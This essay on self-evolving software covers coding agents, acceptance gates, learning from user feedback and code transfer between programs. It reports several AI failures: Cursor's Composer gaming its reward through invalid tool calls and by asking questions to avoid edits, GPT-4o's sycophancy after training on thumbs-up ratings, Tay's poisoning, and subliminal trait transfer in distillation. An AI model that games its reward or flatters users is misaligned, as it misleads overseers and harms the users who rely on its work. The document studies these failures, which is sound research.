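# Software That Evolves by Learning from People and from Other Software, and What It Would Take to Trust It

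## What does it mean for software to evolve by learning?

Self-evolving software uses experience to make lasting changes to its own knowledge, code or model, beyond the options its designers built in. The experience can be a user's correction, another program's reply, an error message or a test result. Most current examples are AI agents that write and repair programs, but engineers had earlier proposed the idea for ordinary systems such as city traffic control. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 108 methods by which coding agents change themselves, of which two date from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 75 from 2026. These counts show that research interest has grown fast, but they don't measure how well the methods work or whether anyone can rely on a program when no person wrote its latest version.

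### Software that people change

Nearly all software in use changes, and people usually make the changes. Meir Lehman, an engineer who began studying programming practice at IBM in 1968, divided programs into two kinds (Godfrey and German, 2013, *On the evolution of Lehman's Laws*). An S-type program, such as a routine that sorts a list, has a complete specification from the start, and a programmer can prove that the program meets it. An E-type program works in the real world, where requirements change. The software in a shop's till, for example, has to change when the tax law changes, however well it was written.

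Lehman summed up his observations of E-type programs in eight "laws of software evolution". The most relevant here is the 1974 law of continuing change, which holds that users find a program less and less satisfactory unless somebody keeps adapting it. Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, trace this to the assumptions that designers build into a program about the world around it. The world then changes, partly because people have started to use the program. Three other laws hold that complexity rises unless maintainers work to hold it down, that users expect more and more functions, and that quality seems to decline without rigorous care. Lehman also held that development is a feedback system with many loops, so nobody can improve it much by changing one step alone. The remaining three laws hold that the process regulates itself, and that the average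 rate of work and the average growth per release stay constant over a product's life.

The evidence for Lehman's laws is weaker than the word "law" suggests. Lehman first based them on releases of one IBM operating system, OS/360. In the 1990s he and his colleagues added data from a financial transaction system that had grown from 977 modules to 2,699 over 21 releases. They concluded only that the new data did not contradict the laws. Godfrey and German report that later studies, particularly of open-source projects with their irregular releases, cast doubt on the three claims about regularity. The law of continuing change has held up much better, and it is the only one that the case for self-evolving software depends on.

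### Software that adjusts itself

Some of the adjusting is routine enough to automate. In the early 2000s IBM promoted "autonomic computing", and two of its researchers, Kephart and Chess, described systems that manage themselves according to an administrator's goals. In the usual design, a program called the manager controls the system that does the work. The manager repeats four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. IBM Research's *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005) shows them as a loop around a shared store of knowledge. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's gives the example of a disk filling up. The manager measures the free space, identifies the problem, plans to request a bigger drive and clean up the disk in the meantime, then carries out the plan.

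As an example of the loop, suppose the owner of a web shop wants pages to load within one second. The manager controls the number of servers and a "dimmer" that sets how many visitors also get optional content such as product recommendations. It monitors the average loading time, which is 1.4 seconds, and analyzes it by comparing it with the owner's limit. It then plans to start another server or, if none is free, to turn the dimmer down, and executes the plan. When traffic falls and the dimmer is back at its maximum, it shuts a server off. Researchers try out rules like these on Moreno, Schmerl and Garlan's *SWIM*, a simulated web application, so they don't have to pay for real servers.

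Self-adaptive software adjusts itself at run time by choosing among options its designers set in advance. For example, if a badly written database query slows down an online shop, the software managing it can add servers to temporarily reduce the delay, but it cannot rewrite the query.

A program can learn and still be limited to the options people have given it. *Emergent Web Server* describes a server with 42 possible combinations of components. A learning method can find out from experience which combination works best for each pattern of traffic, but it can only choose among those 42 unless a person adds a component.

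### Software that changes what it can do

*The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* (Weyns, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes self-evolving from self-adaptive software using the operational domain, the conditions under which a system should achieve its goals. Self-adaptive software handles change within that domain. The paper defines a self-evolving system as one that responds to unanticipated changes by evolving its own architecture, which extends the domain.

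Weyns and colleagues give the example of a city traffic system whose camera lenses get dirty. The system detects an anomaly that its built-in adjustments cannot handle. It searches a "computing warehouse", an online store of components, and finds a module that removes noise from images. It then tests variants of its own design in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy where mistakes do no harm, and replaces the running version with a variant that meets the goals. People still write the modules and may set new goals. When the goals are critical, people also set boundaries on the system's behaviour, and Weyns and colleagues make the system's trustworthiness depend on those boundaries.

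All of this was a proposal with a list of research problems, and it assumed that somebody had already put the noise-removal module into the warehouse with a machine-readable description. In that sense, somebody had anticipated dirty lenses. Language models have since made the assumption less necessary, because they can write the missing module themselves.

Who drives the change also matters. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) defines self-evolution by "the locus of autonomy" as well as by the training method. If a company's engineers select customer conversations every month and retrain a model on them, they are maintaining the software, even though the model learns from users. If the software itself collects the experience and produces the change, it is self-evolving, even if a person has to approve each change.

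### Agents and their three layers

A language model is a neural network that developers train on text until it can write and revise text and program code. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets. By itself, a model only produces text. An agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it act, for example by reading files, running commands and editing code. The harness is the program code and standing instructions around the model that make it an agent. When a programmer asks an agent to repair something, the model proposes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model proposes the next command.

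It follows that an agent can improve while its model stays the same. Wang (2026), in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, gives the examples of learning to find useful information, to choose the right tool, or to check that a task is finished. Zhou and colleagues sort the possibilities by the part that changes, and write the agent at round *t* as

Aₜ = (Sₜ, Hₜ, θₜ)

Here S stands for the stored assets, meaning the notes, skills and tools that the agent keeps and reuses on later tasks. H stands for the harness, which includes the order of the working steps and the division of labour among several agents. θ stands for the weights. Of the 108 methods, 51 mainly change the stored assets, 43 the harness and 14 the weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, belongs with the methods that change the harness.

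The same lesson can go into any of these layers, with different consequences. Take the rule "run the tests before reporting that the work is done". As a note, it has an effect only when the agent retrieves it and the model acts on it. Anyone can read the note, see when the agent used it, and delete it. As a line of harness code, the rule applies to every task, including those with no tests to run. An engineer can still find and remove the line, though other code may depend on it by then. Training the rule into the weights shifts the model's general tendencies, perhaps even in situations that have little to do with testing. Because no single number holds the rule, the owner would normally remove it by going back to an older copy of the weights, losing whatever else the model had learned since.

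This is why deeper changes tend to affect more behaviour and to be harder to trace and reverse. There are exceptions, since a note that the harness loads into every task can affect as much behaviour as a line of code. Deeper changes are also not guaranteed to bring any benefit. In *Conscientious Software*, an earlier essay on programs that look after themselves, Gabriel and Goldman borrowed a comparison with buildings, where people move the desks every day but never move the site. They also wanted every installation to be completely reversible. Changes to stored assets come close to that standard, but changes to weights fall well short of it.

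### Propose, test, keep

Zhou and colleagues describe the process of change in a few lines of symbols, given here in slightly simpler notation. The agent first works on a task *q* in some environment *E*:

(z, τ, f) = Execute(Aₜ, q, E)

The result has three parts. The work product is *z*, for instance a repaired program. The record of what the agent did and saw is τ, and *f* is the feedback, such as test results. An update mechanism *U* turns that experience into a candidate, a proposed new version of the agent:

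A′ = U(Aₜ, τ, f)

The acceptance gate then decides:

Aₜ₊₁ = A′ if the gate accepts the candidate, and Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ if it does not.

The gate can be an automatic test, a person's approval or a rule that lets everything through. A proposal that passes the gate becomes an update, a lasting change that the software makes to itself.

An update is a change to the agent itself, so changing *z* alone is not an update. Suppose a user's calendar program shows meetings at the wrong hour to colleagues abroad. The agent finds that the program stores local times, rewrites it to store universal time, and the tests pass. The user's program is better, but the agent hasn't changed, and it would have to start from scratch if another program had the same fault. If the agent also saves a note, "store times as universal time", and consults it on later jobs, that is an update, because the note changes how the agent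 works.

It may be a bad one. A birthday that a program stores as midnight in universal time can show up a day early for someone in New York. The repair was right for the calendar, and the rule the agent drew from it was too broad. Zhou and colleagues make the general point that a successful repair can leave an overgeneralised memory behind, while a failed attempt can contain a useful diagnosis. So passing tests on the repaired program cannot show that the agent has improved. That takes a comparison of the old and new agent on later tasks, with the same budget for each:

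ΔJ = average over tasks q of [s(Aₜ₊₁, q) − s(Aₜ, q)]

where *s* is the score on a task. Zhou and colleagues keep the name "self-evolving coding agent" for systems that demonstrably gain in this way. For questions of trust a wider usage is more helpful, one that includes software whose updates make it worse.

### Why the gate is hard to set

For this kind of software, trustworthiness means having grounds to expect that it will do what it should after a change. The grounds matter as much as the behaviour, because an agent may work perfectly after an update and still give its owner no reason to rely on it. Adaptability is the ability to meet needs and conditions that nobody foresaw. The two conflict at the gate because its decision is based on an estimate of ΔJ from a limited number of trials, not on ΔJ itself.

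Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks, and a gate decides whether to accept a new version by running the old and new versions on 100 tasks each, with chance affecting each attempt independently. One candidate would raise the true rate to 63%, and another would lower it to 57%. A loose gate that accepts any candidate with the higher score accepts the better one about 64% of the time and the worse one about 31% of the time. A strict gate that requires a lead of at least ten points accepts the worse candidate only about 4% of the time, but it also rejects the better one about five times out of six.

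Real gates seem to do no better than this. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) tested seven methods of agent evolution with six models, over more than ten million model calls. Some proposals were helpful, but selection by score was no better than chance at separating them from harmful ones, and the errors accumulated from round to round. If that holds generally, cleverer proposals will not help much until measurement improves.

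Running more tasks makes the measurement more reliable, but it takes more work and time. With 2,500 tasks per version instead of 100, even the loose gate in the calculation would be right about 98% of the time on both candidates. Zhou and colleagues note that an agent that adopts changes early can use fresh feedback but may act on incomplete evidence, while waiting allows broader checks but delays the benefit.

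More trials help only with the kinds of task that the owner thought to include. When the web shop opens in a country with unfamiliar address formats and tax rules, the old test set doesn't cover either. The gate then has to admit a change on little evidence or leave customers waiting until someone collects more. Refusing every change isn't safe either, because under Lehman's law of continuing change, a frozen program serves its users less and less well even while it still passes its old tests.

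## How can software learn from the people who use and write it?

Software usually has to learn from people about needs that its existing tests don't cover. People may type an example of the result they want, repair a program themselves, comment on a proposed change, or accept some suggestions and ignore others. The software then has to infer a general rule from a few of these actions, which is difficult because almost any action fits several rules, and those rules can give different results on the next case.

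### Examples in a spreadsheet

In programming by example, a user writes the answers for one or two rows and the software searches for a program that produces those answers. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, noticed that people on Excel help forums mostly explained their problems through examples, and that experts often needed several rounds of messages over several days to work out what a user meant. He designed his program to take the expert's place, and Microsoft put it into Excel 2013 as Flash Fill.

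Suppose a user has a column of addresses and wants the city from each. Next to the first address, "243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145", she types "Cambridge". Singh and Gulwani use this example in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* and report that Flash Fill finds more than a million ways to extract the city from that one address. The table applies three of them to another address from the column and to an invented one with a flat number.

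| Candidate rule | 243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145 | 512 Wir Ave,Los Angeles, CA 78911 | 12 Elm St,Apt 4,Boston, MA 02108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the third run of letters | Cambridge | Los | Apt |
| Take the text between the first and second commas | Cambridge | Los Angeles | Apt 4 |
| Take the text between the first and last commas | Cambridge | Los Angeles | Apt 4,Boston |

Flash Fill ranks the candidates and uses the top one. With a hand-written ranking that preferred simple programs, it needed an average of 4.17 examples per task. Singh and Gulwani trained a ranking function on tasks with known answers, aiming to rank some correct program above all the incorrect ones. The function can take into account whether the same character marks both ends of the text, which favours the two comma rules over the first rule in the table. On more than 175 tasks from the Excel team and help forums,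 the trained ranking cut the average to 1.48 examples, and 74% of the tasks needed only one.

A ranking is still a guess about what people usually mean. Gulwani's design could also prompt the user for the answer on a row where the candidate rules gave different results. It might prompt her about the Los Angeles row, and her reply would eliminate the first rule. It would not prompt her about flat numbers if no address in the column had one.

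The remaining ambiguity matters more when the software keeps a rule than when it keeps only the results. Flash Fill leaves only text in the cells, and ICAEW's *Formula by Example* points out that the user has to run it again whenever the data changes. Microsoft gives this limitation as its reason for developing a newer feature, also called Formula by Example, which leaves a working formula instead. With Flash Fill, the user can look down the column once and correct any mistakes, but a formula will also process addresses that arrive next year, when she may no longer be checking. Neither feature is self-evolving, because Excel itself doesn't change, but software that keeps rules for its own later use has the same problem.

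### Repairs that developers have already made

When developers fix a fault, version control stores the code before and after, leaving an example that software can learn from. Fan Long and Martin Rinard at MIT used such examples to build Prophet, a repair program they described in 2016. They collected 777 human repairs from eight open-source projects and used them to train a statistical model of how a correct repair tends to fit the code around it. Given a new fault, Prophet generates many candidate repairs, ranks them with the model and tests them in that order.

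The ranking matters because a wrong repair can pass the tests, for example by disabling a feature that no test covers. Prophet's first passing repair was correct for 15 of 69 real faults, compared with 11 for Long and Rinard's previous system, which ranked candidates by hand-written rules. When Prophet kept searching after the first passing repair, it found correct repairs for three more faults, which still left 51 without one.

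Facebook's Getafix dealt with a narrower problem and came into everyday use. It suggests fixes for warnings from a static analyser, a program that looks for faults without running the code. A common warning is that the code may try to use a missing value. Getafix groups developers' past fixes for the same warning into patterns, from general to specific, and chooses the pattern whose surrounding code best matches the new case. Bader, Scott and colleagues (2019) tested it on 1,268 past fixes for six kinds of warning. Its first suggestion was identical to the developer's fix 12% to 91% of the time, depending on the kind of warning, and its top five suggestions included the developer's fix in 526 cases. These figures probably understate its usefulness, since a fix can be correct without being identical.

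More recent systems extract broader lessons from the same record. In Zhou and colleagues' *Learning to Commit*, an agent attempts an old task, compares its change with the one the developers made, and writes down the differences as guidance on style and design. The evaluation used later changes from the project's history, which is the right way to test a claim about future work, but it centred on one project. SWE-RL instead updates a model's weights by rewarding repairs that resemble the developer's. This saves the effort of running tests, but it can favour one way of writing a repair over others that are just as good.

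### Comments that become rules

Before a team adopts a change to its code, a colleague usually reads it and comments. Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, turned such comments into rules for AI agents working on a platform of more than 35 connected services. When a reviewer points out a kind of mistake that could recur, the team adds a rule to a text file that every agent loads at the start of a session. The agent also works through a checklist before submitting code. An engineer decides which comments should become rules, so the software evolves only partly on its own.

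Again, it is hard to decide how broadly a rule should apply. An early rule required agents to close every object of a certain type, such as a network connection, after using it. A reviewer then caught an agent closing a connection that the surrounding framework was supposed to manage. The new rule forbade this, which contradicted the old rule, so the team had to narrow the old one. *ValiAssist* (2026), a system for teachers who check automatic feedback on students' programs, has a similar problem. When a teacher revises one piece of feedback, the revision shows what to change but not which other cases need the same change, so the teacher has to check where the inferred rule would apply.

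Over four weeks, the number of general rules on Aggarwal and Ghalaty's platform grew from 5 to 18. Seven of the 18 came from human reviewers, and the rest came from automatic reviewers, failures in production and the agents' own analysis. Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of mistake and found that none recurred in 74 "session-exposures" after the rules came in.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The count for each kind of mistake includes every later session, even those where the agent had no opportunity to make it. There were only 11 sessions, and just four were mainly spent writing new code. Zhou and colleagues also note that the study had no control group, so nobody knows how often the mistakes would have recurred without the rules. The study does show that a team can store its corrections in a form that different agents can use.

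Huang, Du and Lan (2026), in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, ran a more controlled test of whether an agent can learn one person's preferences, such as always wanting small local changes rather than broad reorganisation. They took 206 recorded sessions from 13 developers and used about 80% of each person's sessions to write a "skill", a file of instructions about how that person likes to work. To avoid treating a single remark as a lasting preference, they kept an instruction only if the developer's sessions supported it at least twice, in separate sessions. They then replayed the remaining sessions with and without the skill. A language model played the developer, and another scored the results out of 100.

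The personal skills raised the average score in six of eight model combinations, but the mean gain across all eight was only about one point. One of the eight results was statistically significant at the 5% level. If the skills had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about one in three.

In a further comparison, the agent scored 65.3 with no skill, 67.6 with the developer's own skill and 67.8 with a skill written for a different developer. It scored highest, at 68.4, with a general skill drawn from all the developers' sessions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from good general advice. Personal skills helped more when several of the developer's earlier sessions were closely related to the new task. The test may somewhat underestimate their benefit, because the simulated developer followed up only on explicit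 requests, and many personal preferences go unstated.

Studies like these are rare. Zhou and colleagues labelled their 108 methods by the evidence each one uses to change itself. Of these, 99 use execution results, such as whether a program passes its tests, and only five use human judgments. The labels overlap, so some methods use both. People also indirectly influence the 37 methods that use material such as past commits and issue reports. Few methods use people's direct judgments of whether a change was good, probably because reviewers are slow and sometimes disagree, while a computer can run thousands of tests overnight.

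Older self-modifying programs relied more visibly on people. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

### Suggestions that users accept or reject

A company with many users can collect their reactions without asking them to do extra work. Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts the user's next edit and suggests it. The user presses the Tab key to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how Cursor trains Tab's model on whether users accept its suggestions. The training uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward.

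In their simplified example, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns when to show nothing as well as what to suggest. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and other factors.

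The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version no longer match what the current one would suggest. In 2025 Cursor was therefore releasing a new version and collecting data for the next training step every 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson and colleagues say that most other providers release a new model every few months. Cursor's resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of work, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

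Users give software plenty of feedback, but it is crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's method, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who spends eleven seconds checking a good suggestion would therefore teach the model that it was bad. Pressing Tab doesn't prove that the code is correct either, because the user may delete it a minute later.

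By 2026 Cursor was training Composer, the model behind its coding agent, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor released a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and runs a set of tests as the acceptance gate before each release. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest and rely on Cursor's own measures, but they could add up over frequent updates if they continue.

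Composer also learned two kinds of objective hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In one case, the hacking involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to act. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

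The other kind was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so Composer began putting off risky edits by asking the user questions. Questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of responses with an edit fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes such tricks easier to catch. A model that cheats on a simulated task gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and will complain. This is a fair point about broken tool calls, but it is much less reassuring when users like what the model is doing.

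### Why approval is an unreliable teacher

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. Among other changes, its engineers added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Engineers produced the update, so it was ordinary maintenance and not self-evolution, but self-evolving software could easily use the same ratings.

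OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably increased the flattery because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of these ratings, so its size is unknown.

The update also passed the company's checks. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and chose to release the update anyway. User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release, so the same bias could affect both.

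OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was possible because OpenAI still had the old model, but it could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

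Microsoft ran into a cruder form of the problem in March 2016 with Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations on Twitter. Some users set out to make it post racist and abusive messages, partly by telling it to repeat their words, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. This was an early example of poisoning, in which attackers plant harmful material in what a system learns from. The GPT-4o episode is more worrying in one respect, because no one had to intend harm for it to happen.

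One reply is that flattery results from how companies collect approval, and that better-designed feedback would reduce it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for flattery to its release process and promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when users liked the model. These steps are sensible, but OpenAI's two statements give no evidence of how well they work.

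Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, offer more direct evidence. They point out that people usually rate advice before they know how it turns out, so a shopping assistant can get a good rating by claiming that a product has a feature it lacks. In their method, the person giving the rating first sees a simulated outcome, such as the product arriving without the feature. Models trained on these ratings served users' interests substantially better than models trained on immediate ones, in simulations and in a study with human participants. The tests covered shopping, restaurants and online courses, where outcomes are fairly easy to simulate. The outcome of a change to a program's design would be harder to simulate, because the change may cause trouble only years later.

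Rewarding a model with automatic tests instead of people's reactions avoids flattery, but the model can still hack its objective. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it, with the program's tests supplying the reward. Cursor reports that creating such tasks on a large scale led to unexpected hacking.

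## How can software learn from other software?

People give feedback slowly, and they have to notice a fault before they can correct it. Software can sometimes learn instead from another program that already handles the same situation properly. It can observe healthy runs without copying anything, borrow a few lines of code, imitate another model's output, or adopt whole skills. In each case, the software has to determine where the lesson applies and check that it works there. The owner also needs a record of where the lesson came from, so that anyone who finds a fault in the original can find the copies too.

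### Observing healthy runs

*Automatically patching errors in deployed software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) describes ClearView, a system that repairs a Windows program while it runs, without its source code or any human help. ClearView watches normal runs and infers invariants, rules that held every time a particular instruction ran, such as "this length is at least 1". An invariant is a guess from a sample, and a later run could break it for a good reason, so ClearView enforces nothing until a monitor detects a failure, such as the program writing outside the memory it has reserved.

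The monitor then stops the program, which blocks the attack but interrupts the user. When the attack comes again, ClearView looks near the point of failure for invariants that hold in normal runs and break during the attack. It creates patches that each force one of these invariants to hold, tries them on the running program, and drops any patch that fails to help or causes a crash.

One attack on the Firefox browser made it calculate a negative length for a piece of text. The copying routine treated the negative number as a huge positive one and overwrote memory, which let the attacker's code run. The patching tool ClearView had learned that the length was always at least 1, so its patch set any lower value to 1, and Firefox kept running. ClearView needs at least four attacks to produce and test such a patch: one to detect the failure, two to find the learned rule that the attack broke,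 and one to try the patch.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, hired a company to attack Firefox while ClearView was protecting it. The attackers had ClearView's source code and prepared ten attacks. ClearView blocked all ten, and for seven of them it also found a patch that let Firefox keep working. It could patch two more after its developers changed a setting and gave it more examples to learn from. It could not patch the remaining attack, which involved the sum of several lengths, because its invariants could not express such a sum. On average, ClearView took 4.9 minutes from the first attack to a successful patch. The attackers also tried to make it apply a harmful patch, but they found no difference between the patched and original browsers on 57 ordinary web pages.

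These results are impressive, but the developers had prepared for this kind of test. They had ClearView learn from 12 web pages that exercised parts of Firefox with known weaknesses, and it learned only about those parts. Learning also increased the loading time for the 12 pages from 5.2 seconds to 1,600 seconds. Perkins and colleagues propose spreading this work over many computers that run the same program and share what they learn, so that a patch found on one computer can protect the others before anyone attacks them. Matching contexts is easy here because the program is the same on every computer. However, the computers must trust one another, and the test excluded attacks in which one of them sends false data.

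### Taking code from another program

Two programs with quite different code may read the same kind of file, and one program's developers may have handled a rare case that the other's forgot. Sidiroglou-Douskos, Lahtinen and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Error Elimination by Horizontal Code Transfer across Multiple Applications*, built CodePhage, which finds the missing check in the "donor" program and adds it to the "recipient".

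One of their recipients was CWebP, Google's tool for converting images to the WebP format. CWebP multiplies an image's width, height and bytes per pixel to decide how much memory to reserve. One test image was 23,200 pixels wide and 62,848 high. At three bytes per pixel, it needs

23,200 × 62,848 × 3 = 4,374,220,800 bytes

A 32-bit program can count only to 4,294,967,295 before it starts again from zero. CWebP would therefore reserve just 79,253,504 bytes and write past the end of them. CodePhage repaired this in five steps:

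1. **Find a donor.** CodePhage took the oversized image and an ordinary one, and searched for a program that could handle both. It found FEH, an image viewer.
2. **Find the check.** It ran FEH on both images and compared the decisions that depended on width or height. Of 157 such decisions, five came out differently for the two images. The useful one rejected any image with more than 536,870,911 pixels.
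3. **Translate it.** The two programs store width and height under different names. CodePhage rewrote FEH's check in terms of the bytes in the image file, then looked for CWebP variables that held the same values. This reduced the check from 57 operations to four.
4. **Insert it.** CodePhage found 38 places where CWebP had already read both numbers, and the translated check could work in five of them. If an image fails the check, CWebP now exits before it reserves any memory.
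5. **Test it.** CodePhage rebuilt CWebP and ran it on the oversized image. It also compared the new version's output with the old version's on ordinary images, and searched for other images that could cause the same error.

The transfer took four minutes. In the full experiment, CodePhage removed all ten errors across seven recipient programs. Sidiroglou-Douskos and colleagues chose donor programs that could already handle the problem files, so the result shows that transfer works when a suitable donor exists, but not how often one exists.

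The borrowed check also brings the donor's limits. At three bytes per pixel, CWebP's size calculation goes wrong only above about 1.43 billion pixels, but the new version rejects any image above 537 million, including some whose size it could have calculated correctly. Sidiroglou-Douskos and colleagues acknowledge that their tests reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

In *Automated Software Transplantation* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues moved whole features between programs. A programmer marks where the feature starts in the donor program and where it should go in the host program, and supplies tests for both. Their tool, µScalpel, collects all the donor code that the feature might use. It then tries many smaller versions of this code, connecting them to the host's variables in different ways, and uses the tests to guide the search.

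Barr and colleagues tried to move five features into three host programs, with 20 attempts at each of the 15 combinations. Of the 300 attempts, 188 passed every test, with successes in 12 of the combinations. The other three combinations all involved a web server, which waits for requests indefinitely, so some of the hosts' tests never finished.

Success counts like these depend heavily on the tests. The chat program Pidgin came with tests that ran only 8% of its code and none of the transplanted code, and every attempt passed them. Barr and colleagues then wrote more tests, which ran about half of Pidgin's code. Except for the web server, each feature passed in 15 to 18 of its 20 attempts. Transplanting also revealed a fault in one donor's code, which could not handle an empty list. The code never received one in the donor, but it could in Pidgin.

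In a larger trial, µScalpel moved a video encoder from x264 into the media player VLC in 26 hours. VLC's developers had taken an average of 20 days to adapt to each new version of x264, although they were presumably doing other work too. The transplanted encoder was up to eight times slower than the original because µScalpel could not process x264's hand-optimised code. µScalpel also removed some conditions around memory requests because these requests always succeeded in the tests, but the encoder might need those conditions on a computer that is short of memory.

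Copying code also has legal consequences. Permissive licences usually require the copyright notice and licence text to stay with the code. "Copyleft" licences can require anyone who distributes the combined program to offer its source code on the same terms, and proprietary licences may forbid copying. Licensing is a particular concern for CodePhage, which can use closed-source programs as donors.

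### Training on another model's output

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. This is a common way to pass on abilities without copying code, but it can also pass on traits the developers did not intend. Experiments on "subliminal learning" show that developers can miss these traits even when they read the training text.

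Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in July 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers. The student starts as the same model without the instruction and trains only on these numbers. When researchers then ask for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before training.

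Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal calculations in a particular direction, which slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to write the same numbers acquires almost the same shift, which also affects its answers about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher but kept the instruction, the effect nearly disappeared.

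The link between a trait and particular numbers differs from model to model. This would explain why Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely required the teacher and student to start from the same model. When Blank and colleagues applied an OLMo model's own shift for a trait to that model, it became worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with the same trait had written.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the training method. It appeared with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones. It weakened when the added set was too small or too large, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student getting the same standing instructions in training and testing. In one setting, a student whose teacher had a strong preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers, compared with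 8.9% for the original model. Without the standing instructions, the figure was 12.9%. Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile. However, Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably with OpenAI's training service, which Nief and colleagues could not examine because OpenAI does not publish the method.

Other studies from 2026 found the effect in more places without making it much more predictable:

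- *Kinds of data:* *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new training tasks it tried. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found it in faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, though only two of five traits passed strongly.
- *Different models:* *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original result but found that some models do not show it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students from two families on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with an instruction to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers and the Llama student in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. Each setting had only one run.
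- *Later generations:* *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains of models that each trained on the previous one's numbers. Where the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly.

The student may not even acquire its teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how much training raised the probability of each answer the student could give. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. A developer who tests the student only for the teacher's known traits could therefore miss the change.

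So far, these experiments mostly concern harmless preferences. They are still a strong reason to record which model produced any training data, because knowing the source may reveal a risk that reading the data does not. Current evidence suggests that a student model from a different family is less exposed to this risk but not immune.

### Agents that share what they learn

Agents can also exchange stored assets directly. In Group-Evolving Agents (Weng et al., 2026), agents share experience within a group as they evolve. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) groups this system with others that mainly rewrite the code an agent uses to decide what to do next.

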